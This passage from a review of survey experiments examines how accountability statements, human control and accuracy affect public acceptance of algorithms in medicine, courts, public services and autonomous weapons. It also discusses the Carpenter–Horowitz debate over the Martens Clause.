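*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, the largest recent American study, has a similar emphasis. It reports a conjoint experiment on 3,000 people, run from December 2024 to January 2025, that tested how data quality, performance, governance and clinician oversight affect patients' choices. Clinician oversight may prevent an error, but it does not determine who is liable if one occurs.

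Patients do seem to think about liability. Ploug and colleagues cite an earlier study in which liability was one of several concerns that made clinical AI devices seem riskier. As with car buyers, that worry does not mean that a promise of compensation would change what patients are willing to use.

### Following the algorithm or overruling it

Legal scholars worry that algorithms let officials avoid blame. If a judge releases a defendant on an algorithm's recommendation and the defendant reoffends, the judge can blame the algorithm. A judge who overruled the algorithm has no such excuse and may look reckless. On this view, officials will tend to follow the algorithm's recommendations.

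Ozer and colleagues tested whether the public assigns blame this way. Their American respondents read about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then causes another crash and kills a pedestrian. In the control version, the judge decides alone. In the other versions, the judge first hears from an algorithm, an experienced probation officer or both. The advice is either probation, which the judge follows, or prison, which the judge overrules. Respondents then rated how much they blamed the judge, from 1 to 10.

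In the 2021 data, respondents blamed a judge who had followed the algorithm more than one who had decided alone, by 9 per cent of the scale, or about 0.8 points. Overruling the algorithm raised blame by 6 per cent. The difference between following and overruling was not significant, and advice from the probation officer had much the same effect as advice from the algorithm. When the judge had followed the algorithm, respondents blamed it too, but did not blame the judge any less as a result. Similarly, Australians who rated blame for car crashes assigned more blame in total when a machine was driving.

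A repeat in March 2022 found smaller increases that were no longer significant. Ozer and colleagues estimate that about 66 per cent of the effect of following the algorithm, or 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1, came from a belief that the judge should have relied more on his or her own judgement. The whole effect was therefore about

0.017 / 0.66 ≈ 0.026

which is less than a third of the 2021 figure. The explanation itself is plausible, and respondents' comments support it. One wrote of judges that "they hold the office". But the researchers could not randomise that belief, and people who already blamed the judge may have adopted it as a reason.

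Although the averages were small, respondents disagreed somewhat. When the judge overruled the algorithm, respondents who trusted experts most blamed the judge about 33 per cent more than those who trusted experts least. Many people evidently saw nothing wrong with ignoring the algorithm's advice.

Officials may not know that the public reacts like this. Ozer and colleagues cite Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky, which found that a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made judges about 50 per cent more likely to be lenient in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that judges expect to be blamed less if things go wrong after they follow the recommendation. Judges may be thinking of blame from newspapers or colleagues rather than the public, in which case they could still be right.

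The result suggests that an accountability statement telling Americans a judge will answer for a decision adds little, because they hold the judge responsible with or without an algorithm. The advice slightly raised blame in the 2021 data but did not affect whether respondents would vote for the judge, which is another example of blame changing without a change in acceptance. However, votes measure acceptance of the judge, and the researchers did not ask whether courts should use the algorithm.

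### Taking the decision to court

People harmed by an algorithm might conclude that there is nobody to sue. If so, a responsibility gap would keep bad systems from being challenged in court. Treyger and colleagues looked for this effect by giving 5,000 Americans two stories.

In one story, a well-qualified applicant submits a résumé, completes a video interview and does not get the job. In the other, a state agency wrongly flags an unemployed person's application for benefits as potentially fraudulent and denies it. The second story has real precedents, including a Michigan system that ran from 2013 to 2015 and made thousands of mistaken findings of fraud. For each story, about half of the respondents, chosen at random, read that an algorithm had made the assessment, and the rest read that people had. Both versions left out who would answer for a mistake.

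In the hiring story, 65 per cent of respondents called the process unfair when an algorithm had assessed the applicant, compared with 23 per cent when human-resources staff had. In the benefits story the figures were 70 and 42 per cent. Part of that gap comes from the order of the stories, since people who had already read about a hiring algorithm were more likely to call the benefits algorithm unfair (74 per cent, against 65 per cent of those who had not).

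Doubts about accuracy explain more of this than suspicions of bias do. In the hiring story, 80 per cent thought the algorithm might not identify the best candidates, while 60 per cent thought this of the staff. The figures for possible bias against certain groups were closer, at 55 per cent for the algorithm and 53 per cent for the staff. Among people who found the hiring process unfair, more suspected bias when humans had made the decision (73 per cent) than when an algorithm had (63 per cent). This fits the finding by Bigman and colleagues that people are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. An employer that uses an algorithm to hire might therefore face more complaints about mistakes and less anger about prejudice.

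Respondents then imagined themselves in the applicant's place and said how likely they were to take various steps. The report gives the answers of those who had called the process unfair:

| Likely response | Hiring, algorithm | Hiring, staff | Benefits, algorithm | Benefits, staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take no action | 57% | 57% | 24% | 33% |
| Complain or appeal | 49% | 46% | 87% | 80% |
| File a lawsuit | 25% | 28% | 43% | 41% |
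| Join a class action | 48% | 42% | 61% | 56% |

Algorithms did not discourage people from taking legal action. In the hiring story, the only significant difference was that class actions were more popular against the algorithm. In the benefits story, people were also more likely to appeal, and less likely to do nothing, when an algorithm had made the mistake. The likelihood of suing did not differ significantly in either story.

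These comparisons are no longer fully random, because the algorithm itself affected who called the process unfair. Only 600 of the 2,560 people who read about human recruiters did so, and they may have been unusually ready to complain about anything. An alternative is to count potential complainants as a share of everyone who read each version. In the hiring story, 1,593 of the 2,440 people who read about the algorithm thought it unfair, and 48.5 per cent of those would probably complain or appeal:

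0.485 × 1,593 / 2,440 ≈ 32 per cent

The same calculation gives 11 per cent for human recruiters. In the benefits story it gives 61 per cent for the algorithm and 33 per cent for the agency's staff. These figures leave out people who would have complained even though they thought the process fair. Even so, they suggest that an employer or agency that switched to an algorithm would face considerably more challenges, mainly because more people would feel wronged.

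Willingness to sue is a poor measure of acceptance. Someone willing to sue may want the algorithm gone, or may tolerate it because they could sue if it made a mistake. To test whether legal remedies make algorithms more acceptable, researchers would have to tell randomly chosen respondents that rejected applicants can appeal to a named official or claim damages from the employer, and then ask all respondents whether the employer should use the algorithm.

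Such a statement would have to name a body that people trust. Fewer than a quarter of the Americans in the RAND survey had much confidence that the government could make sure algorithms decide fairly. About half had confidence in technology companies, and about half in nongovernmental scientific organisations. In the Chinese experiment, by contrast, people trusted expert supervisors least.

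## Human control and accuracy as rival explanations

The Danes who preferred a "responsible" physician may simply have wanted a doctor to make the decision. People who accept the night bus because its director will answer in court may just think the bus is safer. An accountability statement could therefore change acceptance through accountability itself, human control or perceived accuracy, and researchers need to find out which of the three matters.

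Most of the relevant experiments varied human control or accuracy but not who is held accountable for harm. Accuracy has a strong effect when people can compare figures side by side, as when Americans chose between drones. Human control usually increases acceptance, but the size of the effect varies considerably. There is much less evidence on the effect of accountability alone.

### Human involvement when people know the error rate

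A common proposal for making government algorithms acceptable is to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must make or approve each decision before it takes effect. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this proposal in the United Kingdom in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*. They preregistered their hypotheses and surveyed 2,143 people in December 2019.

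Respondents chose five times between two systems for deciding work visas, and five times between two systems for residents' parking permits. For half of them, the parking rules depended on location and left officials little discretion. For the other half, the rules depended on need and caring responsibilities and left officials a lot. Every system used an algorithm. This table shows how many percentage points each improvement added to a system's chance of being chosen:

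| Improvement | Work visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is right 99% of the time, not 80% | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| Applicants can appeal | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| Officials make 75% of the decision, not none of it | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Details of the algorithm are available on request | 3 | 5 | 3 |

For visas, having officials make most of the decision was worth about as much as 4 extra points of accuracy:

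19 × 4/18 ≈ 4

Horvath and colleagues also report that people preferred only a little human input where officials had much discretion. Their evidence is a 4-point gain at 25 per cent human involvement, significant only at the 10 per cent level, so it is safer to say that human involvement hardly mattered there.

The experiment may understate the value of human control. Even when the algorithm made the whole decision, respondents read that an administrator "processes the application", so a person always seemed to be involved. It is also hard to picture an official making 75 per cent of a decision. Finally, respondents could not choose an official working alone, because every system used an algorithm.

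If people want officials mainly to catch the algorithm's mistakes, human involvement should matter more to them when the algorithm is wrong one time in five than when it is wrong one time in a hundred. Horvath and colleagues found no such pattern. The standard errors on these comparisons were 2 to 3 points, so the study could have missed a modest effect, but not one large enough to make human involvement matter as much as accuracy.

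The right to appeal comes closest to accountability, because it obliges the authority to defend its decision. It was worth at least twice as much as human involvement for every kind of permit. But appeals also correct mistakes, and people may value them for that reason alone.

In the United States, Waldman and Martin (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, found a much larger effect of human oversight. They recruited 294 people on Mechanical Turk, who each read 30 short descriptions of programs that make public decisions, such as which potholes to fix or which prisoners to release on parole. The programs' error rates ranged from 10 to 50 per cent. The organisation hired a professional to oversee the decision, only notified citizens that a program was making it, or did neither. Respondents rated how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate on a slider from −100 to 100.

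Each extra 10 points of error lowered legitimacy by 10.8. Hiring an overseer raised it by 11.1 compared with notification, so the overseer was worth about 10 points of accuracy. Compared with having neither, the overseer raised legitimacy by

11.1 + 23.0 = 34.1

which is worth about 32 points of accuracy. Oversight mattered most for parole, where it added 19 points over notification, and made no significant difference for potholes.

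Part of the gap between the American and British results probably comes from the comparison group. Americans who saw the version with neither safeguard read that the organisation did not notify citizens or provide oversight, and they may have been reacting to that explicit statement. The comparison with notification is fairer, and there the effect of an overseer is still more than twice the effect of an official among British respondents.

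Respondents always knew the error rate, so they had less reason to treat the overseer as a sign of an accurate program. But they read about the errors before they read about the overseer, and may have expected the professional to reduce them. A professional overseer might check individual cases, take the blame for bad decisions, or both, and Waldman and Martin did not vary these separately.

In a parallel survey, 305 people rated the same decisions when a group of people made them. Each extra 10 points of error lowered rated legitimacy by 14.8, more than it did for the program, so people do not excuse mistakes just because a human made them.

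### Whether a human seems more accurate

When researchers do not state an error rate, people have to guess it, and they may guess that a process involving a human is more accurate. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, measured these guesses. Their 1,598 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk in the United States, read about three public decisions: where police should search people for weapons, which students a school should admit, and where refugees should settle. The researchers assigned each participant one of four procedures, which stayed the same in all three stories. Participants rated its fairness and its accuracy from 1 to 7:

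| Procedure | Fairness | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Official decides alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| Program advises and the official always does a separate analysis | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| Program advises and the official only sometimes does a separate analysis | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| Program decides and no one can overrule it | 4.64 | 4.83 |

The fairest and least fair procedures differ by a modest 0.56 points, a little over a third of a standard deviation. People rated an official who usually follows the program about as fair as an official working alone, so they did not seem to need a thorough human check of every case.

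Perceived accuracy seems to explain much of why people prefer a program combined with a careful official, but little of why they dislike full automation. With controls for background and scenario, the combination scored 0.25 points higher on fairness than the official alone. That advantage fell to 0.11 when the researchers also controlled for perceived accuracy. The program that nobody could overrule scored 0.25 points lower than the official alone, and the same adjustment reduced the gap only to 0.21.

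Participants rated accuracy immediately after fairness, and people who like a procedure tend to rate it highly on both. That would exaggerate how much accuracy explains, yet accuracy still explains little of the dislike of full automation. The remaining 0.21 points could reflect a wish for human control, but they could equally reflect concern about accountability, because respondents may not have known who would answer for a decision that no official could change.

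Human control also helps only if people trust the humans. In the policing story, the official alone scored 4.51 and the program alone 4.50. For school admissions, the scores were 5.15 and 4.70. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that distrust of the police explains the difference between the two stories.

American military officers also favour some human control. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment run in October 2023 on officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. It varied technical, operational and oversight features of AI for strategic decisions. Officers trusted AI more when its purpose was not lethal, when it was more precise, when humans kept some control and when there was international oversight. Lushenko takes these results as evidence against earlier claims that soldiers defer uncritically to machines.

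Lushenko defines trust as deciding to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. By that definition, international oversight may have raised trust because officers thought a supervised system would work better, not because they wanted someone outside the armed forces to hold commanders to account. The officers might also have to answer for the AI's failures themselves, so their views are a poor guide to what the public would accept.

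### A signature and a reason

An official's signature on a letter shows both that a person made the decision and who that person is. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, used a signature to mark human decisions in an experiment with 4,250 people in Germany. Participants read letters about an asylum seeker's request to move to another reception centre, a child's daycare place and admission to a master's programme. Letters without a signature stated that the decision was fully automated. Each letter also gave one of four kinds of reason, or none.

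The average fairness rating, again from 1 to 7, was 0.58 points lower for automated decisions than for signed ones when the letter gave no reason. When it explained what had caused the outcome in the reader's own case, the gap was

0.58 − 0.39 = 0.19 points

A causal explanation raised the perceived fairness of signed decisions by 0.82 points and of automated decisions by 1.22. Both effects are larger than that of having a human decide. Referring only to "applicable regulations" raised perceived fairness much less and did not narrow the gap between signed and automated decisions.

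Giving reasons is part of accountability, and the letters suggest that a public body can do it without naming anyone. But an explanation also helps readers judge whether the decision was correct. A mother told that her chosen daycare centres are all full has less reason to suspect a mistake. The improvement may therefore have come from perceived accuracy, which the experiment did not measure.

Henning and Langenbach conclude that individual reasons effectively closed the gap for asylum seekers and students. The evidence for this is good for students, where the remaining difference was below 0.1 points. For asylum seekers, a causal explanation left a difference of 0.18 points (p = 0.17). That implies a confidence interval of about −0.07 to 0.43, so a gap of nearly half a point is still possible. For daycare places, the gap shrank but remained significant.

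The signature's effect is ambiguous in the same way as the Danish doctor's. Readers may have found the signed letters fairer because an official had considered the case, or because they knew whom to complain to. No version of the letter stated that a program made the decision and that the head of the office was accountable for it, which would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

### What people give up for better performance

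Most people say that both transparency and accuracy matter when asked directly. *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement* (König, Felfeli and colleagues, 2022) reports two conjoint experiments, with more than 3,000 Germans in total, that tested how much of one people would give up for the other. Respondents judged algorithms that predicted burglaries, except for some in the larger experiment, who judged algorithms that predicted skin cancer.

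Each respondent saw ten pairs of algorithms and could choose either one or neither. The algorithms differed in four ways:

- whether the people affected had no say in the design, gave opinions on it, or had to consent to it;
- whether only the developer knew how it worked, the organisation using it knew too, or independent experts had tested it;
- what share of burglaries or cancers it predicted;
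- whether it cost each household 6, 12 or 18 euros a year.

König and colleagues conclude that people readily give up transparency and public involvement for small gains in effectiveness. In the burglary experiment, people valued letting the police know how the algorithm worked as much as predicting another 4.5 per cent of burglaries, and they valued testing by independent experts no more than that. They also preferred an algorithm that predicted 10 per cent of burglaries, with no transparency or public involvement, to no algorithm.

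Whether 4.5 points is a small gain depends on the starting point. The weakest algorithm predicted only 5 per cent of burglaries, so a rise to 9.5 per cent nearly doubles the number that the police could anticipate. Each point added about 0.15 to an algorithm's utility. Transparency therefore multiplied the odds of choosing an algorithm by

e^(4.5 × 0.15) ≈ 2

Raising its success rate from 5 to 15 per cent multiplied them by

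e^(10 × 0.15) ≈ 4.5

Respondents put effectiveness first, but they did not treat transparency as trivial.

The experiments provide less evidence about accountability than their conclusion suggests. An expert audit can reveal that an algorithm is biased, but it does not determine who is accountable for the bias. König and colleagues did not name anyone as responsible. They also left out the choice between full automation and a human in the loop because they considered full automation unrealistic for predicting burglaries and cancer.

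When people are not comparing algorithms, performance matters much less. *Algorithms in the public sector* (Wenzelburger, König and colleagues, 2022) appears to use the same 2,661 respondents as the larger of the two experiments. Respondents were randomly assigned to see algorithms that predicted either 5 to 15 per cent or 85 to 95 per cent of cases. After making their choices, they answered four general questions about whether the police or doctors should use such algorithms, and the researchers combined the answers into an acceptance score from 0 to 1.

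This large difference in performance raised acceptance by only 0.03. By comparison, acceptance was 0.11 higher among the most trusting respondents than among the least trusting in the policing case, and 0.15 higher in the skin cancer case, after adjustment for other characteristics. Trust here means trust in the institutions that would use the algorithm, such as the police and the courts, or doctors and hospitals.

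Wenzelburger and colleagues conclude that performance matters much less than trust and the importance people attach to security or health. That comparison favours trust, because it sets the most trusting person against the least trusting. The typical difference in trust between respondents, one standard deviation, was about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. It goes with a difference in acceptance of

0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03

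which is the same as the effect of performance. The researchers also did not randomise trust. People who approve of the police may approve of whatever the police use, whether or not they have thought about who would answer for its mistakes.

The same people thus gave performance great weight when choosing between algorithms and almost none when judging algorithms in general. They probably did not know what counts as a good success rate, which they needed to know to judge whether any algorithm was good enough, but not to tell which of two was better. In line with this, telling respondents that human experts predicted only 2.1 per cent of burglaries did not change their choices.

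### An experiment that would separate the three effects

To find out which of the three changes acceptance, researchers could vary accountability, control and accuracy independently. Suppose a council uses a program to assess claims for housing benefit. Each respondent reads one of eight descriptions, which combine three sentences in every possible way:

- **Accountability:** the text either says that Helen Marsh, the head of benefits, will have to answer for any wrongful refusal, or names no one.
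- **Control:** either an official decides each claim after reading the program's advice, or the program decides.
- **Accuracy:** the text either says that 5 in every 100 final decisions are wrong, or gives no error rate.

Helen Marsh never decides claims herself, so naming her does not add human control over the decisions. The error rate is the same whoever decides and whether or not the text names her. Respondents who believe this rate have no reason to think that naming her, or having an official decide, makes the process more accurate.

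The outcome question asks whether the council should use the system. Here are some invented results, as the percentage who say yes:

| Who decides | Error rate | No one named | Helen Marsh named | Effect of naming her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Not stated | 30 | 38 | +8 |
| Program | Stated | 40 | 43 | +3 |
| Official | Not stated | 46 | 48 | +2 |
| Official | Stated | 48 | 49 | +1 |

When the program decides and the text gives no error rate, naming Helen Marsh raises acceptance by 8 points. When the text states the error rate, the increase is 3 points. About 5 of the 8 points therefore came from respondents assuming that she would make the system more accurate, and the other 3 are the best estimate of the effect of accountability itself.

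The effect of human control shrinks in the same way. Giving the decision to an official raises acceptance by 16 points when the text names no one and gives no error rate (46 − 30), by 8 when it gives the error rate (48 − 40), and by 6 when it also names Helen Marsh (49 − 43). Those 6 points are the value people place on having a human decide, apart from any belief that the human will be more accurate or will have to answer for mistakes.

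An experiment without these combinations could easily mislead, even if its results were right for the scenarios it tested. A researcher who tested only the program with no stated error rate would attribute an 8-point effect to accountability. One who tested only systems in which an official decides would find an effect of 1 or 2 points and might conclude that accountability does not matter.

Researchers can write the whole design as one equation. Let N be 1 when the text names Helen Marsh, H be 1 when an official decides, and E be 1 when the text states the error rate; otherwise each is 0. The percentage who accept the system is then

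Y = 30 + 8N + 16H + 10E − 6NH − 5NE − 8HE + 4NHE

The −5 on NE is how much of the accountability effect disappears once people know the error rate. The −6 on NH is the overlap between accountability and control when people don't know the error rate. Someone who learns that an official decides may already assume that the official will answer for mistakes, so naming Helen Marsh adds less.

Researchers would need to choose the stated error rate carefully. If most people imagine that the program is wrong 20 per cent of the time, they will be pleasantly surprised to read that it is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and the 10E in the equation measures that reaction. A rate of 40 per cent would disappoint them. Researchers could ask a separate group what rate they expect, or test two rates. They should also ask respondents afterwards how often they think the system makes mistakes, since some will not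 believe that an official and a program are equally accurate.

The design needs a large sample because it compares effects with one another. To reliably detect the 5-point difference between the two accountability effects, with acceptance near 40 per cent, researchers would need roughly 3,000 people in each group, or 24,000 in all. They would need far fewer if each person rated several descriptions, as in Waldman and Martin's study, but this would draw attention to whichever sentence changes.

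None of the experiments described so far has separated the effect of assigning blame from the effects of human control and accuracy. The American drone experiment always showed the accountability statement with a risk figure. Wang and colleagues varied who had to answer for a welfare decision and had staff confirm it in every version, but they did not state an error rate. The British experiment varied control and accuracy but did not name anyone as accountable. Waldman and Martin came closest, because they varied both error and oversight. Their design would still need versions with no error rate, and separate sentences for the person who checks decisions and the person who answers for them.

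## How wording and question format change the results

An experiment that varies accountability, control and accuracy separately still tests only one way of wording them. People might answer differently if the text called the council's program a robot, described a family it had already wrongly refused, or asked them to compare it with a human caseworker. Researchers have studied the effects of such differences mostly in surveys about blame and about autonomous weapons. Few have reworded an accountability statement, so applying the results to those statements takes some inference.

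### What the text calls the machine

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call the weapons "killer robots", and critics accuse the campaigners of trying to frighten people. The political scientist Charli Carpenter tested this accusation in a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans, which she reported on the academic blog Duck of Minerva. Half of the respondents read a question about weapons in dry military language, and the other half read one about "lethal robots". A second question, about a campaign for a ban, used "killer robots" for only half of the respondents. Neither label made much difference. With 500 people per version, the survey could reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more. The phrase could still add a little to public opposition, but it can't account for most of it.

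Kevin Young and Carpenter, who seem to have analysed the same survey, also looked at science fiction. They explain on the political science site Good Authority that half of the respondents answered the questions about weapons first and then said which films and series they had seen, while the other half did the reverse. The order had no significant effect overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more so when they were asked about films first, but this held only for the most devoted fans.

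A label can matter more when it suggests that the machine has something like a mind. In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) wrote short accounts of 24 accidents in settings such as factories and hospitals. In one, either "an autonomous fabrication robot" or "a fabrication machine" is moving a metal rod along a production line when the rod pierces a worker's shoulder. The two versions were otherwise identical. In the first study, 145 internet users from North America and the United Kingdom blamed the robot 0.29 points more than the machine on a seven-point scale. The difference was 0.35 in a second study of 143 people. Participants also credited the robot with more agency, meaning abilities such as planning and self-control, and this difference accounted statistically for about half of the extra blame.

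The label did not change how much people blamed the manager in charge of safety. The difference was 0.03 points, with a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.15, so any real effect is tiny. Calling the night bus a robot would therefore probably make people blame the bus more, but not its director less. *We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous* (World Economic Forum, 2019) describes a North Carolina State University study in which the 164 participants tended to blame a robot for a workplace accident only if they believed it was autonomous.

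Meier and colleagues found that when people blamed one party more, they blamed the other less. Their scenarios gave people a reason to do this, because each party had either broken a norm or kept to it, and one party's mistake can excuse the other. People can't tell from the word "robot" alone whether a manager was careless.

Human-like descriptions are a subtler kind of label. Between January and May 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages of articles about either recommendation systems or the language models behind chatbots. One version of the language-model text said that nobody understands how the models "think", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by how responsible each was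 for a series of harms, such as a customer finding a restaurant closed after its chatbot gave the wrong opening hours. Across the two technologies, the data favoured little or no effect of human-like language on the ranking of any of the three parties.

A ranking would probably have missed the effect that Dawtry and Callan found, which may be why this result seems to contradict theirs. In their third experiment, 282 people read about an armed robot that killed a civilian girl during a raid. Blame for the robot averaged 2.95 when the text described it as less sophisticated and 3.53 when it was more sophisticated. The commanding officer averaged about 5.0 in both versions, and the operator averaged 4.9 in the first and 4.7 in the second. The robot's blame rose by more than half a point, but its average was still the lowest of the three. A forced ranking also cannot show people blaming everyone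 more, as the Australians who read about driverless cars did.

### Carpenter, Horowitz and the public conscience

Carpenter's main finding in 2013 started an argument about how much researchers should tell respondents before asking for an opinion. When she asked how people felt about machines making lethal targeting decisions, 55 per cent were opposed (nearly 40 per cent of the sample strongly so), 26 per cent were in favour and 18 per cent were unsure. She wrote on Duck of Minerva that opposition was highest among serving military personnel.

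She also asked people to explain their answers. In an article for Good Authority, she reported that supporters mostly wanted to protect American troops. Opponents worried about civilians and about taking human judgement and conscience out of killing. She thought these reasons mattered in international law because of the Martens Clause.

The Martens Clause is named after the Russian delegate who read out the declaration behind it at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. In cases that the treaties on war do not cover, it keeps people under the protection of principles that come from established custom and from "the laws of humanity and the requirements of the public conscience", as quoted in Ticehurst's *The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict*. Later treaties repeat the clause with small changes, and campaigners argue that it counts against autonomous weapons because the public finds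 them shocking.

Lawyers disagree about what the clause does. Robert Sparrow described the main readings on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2017). On the narrow reading, which powerful states usually prefer, the clause only confirms that customary law still applies. On the broad reading, which human rights organisations often favour, a weapon can be unlawful because it offends the public conscience, even if no treaty mentions it. A moderate reading allows lawyers to use the clause to interpret existing treaties but not to derive a specific ban from it. Public opinion therefore matters legally only on the broad reading and perhaps the moderate one. The Lieber Institute's *Revisiting Customary IHL Series* objects that people who treat the clause as a rule in its own right seldom say what the rule contains.

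Human Rights Watch replies that the clause has already helped produce a ban on blinding laser weapons. In the 1990s, critics described these weapons as abhorrent to the conscience of humanity, and states agreed to prohibit them in 1995.

In 2016 the political scientist Michael Horowitz published an experiment that put a version of Carpenter's question to a convenience sample of Americans. Among respondents given no context, 48 per cent opposed autonomous weapons, 38 per cent supported them and 15 per cent were unsure. Opposition was lower among those who read that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Horowitz concluded that opposition depends on context and that it was too early to say that the weapons violate the public conscience.

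Carpenter's response on Duck of Minerva made three objections:

- **Leading questions.** Respondents can be steered almost anywhere, so researchers who want to know what people think should ask in plain terms and then ask why. If she had described weapons turning on their masters, she wrote, Horowitz would have been the first to complain.
- **One-sided scenarios.** Horowitz tested possible advantages of the weapons but not the things that opponents feared, such as civilian deaths or malfunctions.
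- **The wrong quantity.** The experiment measured when people will set a moral concern aside for practical reasons, and a conscience is supposed to constrain exactly that. Some Americans become more willing to accept torture when a scenario tells them that it works, but a majority still opposed it throughout the Bush years.

Horowitz said he had tested whether attitudes depend on framing, as political scientists routinely do, and had not tried to measure the public conscience. He argued that few people have firm views on autonomous weapons, and that politicians and campaigners will shape those views by how they present the weapons. He also doubted that a neutral question exists, because somebody who opposes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones, whatever they think of autonomy.

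Horowitz answered the charge of bias by pointing out that some respondents had read that the weapons were no more effective than others. He said he had left out a version in which they were less effective because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed them, so the informative test was whether favourable information could weaken that opposition. In a longer reply, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, he added that the Martens Clause does not limit the public conscience to judgements that ignore consequences.

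Carpenter replied in the comments that she objected only to the legal conclusion, not to survey experiments. She said Horowitz had asked people to "turn their consciences off" long enough to answer his questions.

She is right about that conclusion. If people accept a weapon because it keeps their own soldiers safe, their acceptance is little evidence that they think it humane. But her plain question does not measure moral judgement alone either, because respondents fill in the missing facts themselves. The Americans who read about the drone strike in Nigeria without any risk figures assumed that the autonomous drone would make more mistakes. Information equivalence therefore fails even when the question does not describe the weapon, since respondents are partly opposing the inaccuracy they assume.

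The same experiment comes close to the humanitarian test that Carpenter found missing. Most people who read that the remote-controlled drone was more likely to hit civilians chose the autonomous one. They had a moral reason to change their minds, so they were presumably still acting on their consciences. People who supported autonomous weapons in Carpenter's 2013 survey rarely gave that reason, which suggests that people answer open questions with the considerations they already have in mind and leave out some that would change their views.

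Sparrow would not use either kind of survey to settle the legal question, because the relevant public is the whole world, most people know little about the weapons, and their opinions can shift quickly. He argues that the public conscience emerges after people with different perspectives have given one another reasons, rather than from adding up their separate opinions.

### Which opinions move

In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults about developing weapons that use AI. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*, 48 per cent were opposed and 39 per cent in favour. When the question included the premise that another country was developing such weapons, support rose to 53 per cent, and the share who strongly supported them roughly doubled to 25 per cent.

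If the same people answered both questions in turn, some may have taken the second as an invitation to reconsider. *AI on the Battlefield?* avoids this problem with an experiment on 2,500 Americans. It found that information about rivals or allies developing lethal autonomous weapons increased support for these weapons, but competition from other countries did not change support for global cooperation to limit them. These results are compatible, because people can want their own country to keep up and also want a treaty.

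Horowitz went further in remarks reported in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, saying that moral qualms go away once people hear that adversaries are developing the technology. The Gallup figures do not support a claim that strong, since 47 per cent still did not say they were in favour.

In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) used two waves of a large American election survey to sort people by whether their view is a moral conviction and whether it concerns the weapon itself or its results. Moral conviction was common, but opponents had different reasons, and some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. In a 2020 draft, Horowitz and Maxey called the resulting types moral instinct, moral outcome, operational outcome and technology sceptics.

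These types suggest who might respond to an accountability statement. Someone who thinks that no machine should kill a person has no reason to relent because a colonel may stand trial. Someone whose moral worry is about dead civilians might relent, if they expect the threat of a trial to make the colonel careful. People who care only whether the mission succeeds may not see the point of the statement at all. Suppose that a fifth of respondents have a concern that accountability could answer, and that the statement raises acceptance among them by 10 percentage points. The average effect is then

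0.2 × 10 = 2 points

which the American drone experiment would almost certainly have missed.

How a question describes the system also determines which objections it raises. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 about six military uses of AI, from non-lethal decision support to fully autonomous lethal force. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions was associated with lower support for that use, but was not broadly related to support across all six. A survey about "AI in the armed forces" might therefore find little concern about who answers for harm because few respondents are picturing a machine that kills.

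### Before or after the harm, and one system or two

An accountability statement made before any harm is a promise. When it comes after a harm, people can ask whether the person it names deserves the blame and whether punishment would be enough. Participants in the Chinese crash experiment read the authority's ruling after a pedestrian had died, and harsh rulings were associated with a lower intention to buy. Americans in the drone experiment read the statement before anyone had died, and it had no detectable effect. The two studies differ in many other ways, so timing isn't the obvious explanation. A researcher could test the effect of timing in the night bus scenario by putting the sentence about the director before or after the report of the injured cyclist, and asking everyone about acceptance at the end.

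Question format also affects how important accountability appears. About half of the opponents in the Ipsos poll said they were concerned about unaccountable weapons, but only about 4 per cent of the drone experiment's control group mentioned responsibility when explaining their choice in their own words. The samples differed, but poll respondents may also agree with a reason they had never thought of before. Asking people to choose between two weapons also hides any concern that applies equally to both.

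Carpenter's survey asked about a single kind of weapon and let people answer in their own words. She lists moral accountability among opponents' key concerns. One opponent wrote that removing the person who watches the destruction amounts to "washing your hands" of the pain. That respondent probably wanted someone to feel responsible, and telling people that officers answer for *unlawful* deaths does not assure them that anyone will.

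Asking people to rate each system separately and then choose between them would show more than either question alone. If naming a responsible officer raises the ratings of both the autonomous and the non-autonomous drone by half a point, it has reassured people about drone strikes but given them no reason to switch to the autonomous drone. A study that asked only for ratings of the autonomous drone would report this as support for autonomy.

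### One message or several

Hou and colleagues gave another 97 Americans articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI, including a comparison with nuclear weapons. Afterwards, the readers viewed AI's effect on society much less positively and had less confidence that testing could make it safe. Their rankings of users' and developers' responsibility barely changed. The data were 4.8 times as likely if the ranking of users' responsibility had stayed the same as if it had changed. For developers, the ratio was 3.3.

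The change in views on society is convincing because the question was the same before and after. The questions about safety testing and responsibility differed between the two rounds, which may have created or hidden some of the change. Even so, a text strong enough to make people's general view of AI more negative had no visible effect on whom they held responsible, and a single sentence about accountability is a much weaker treatment.

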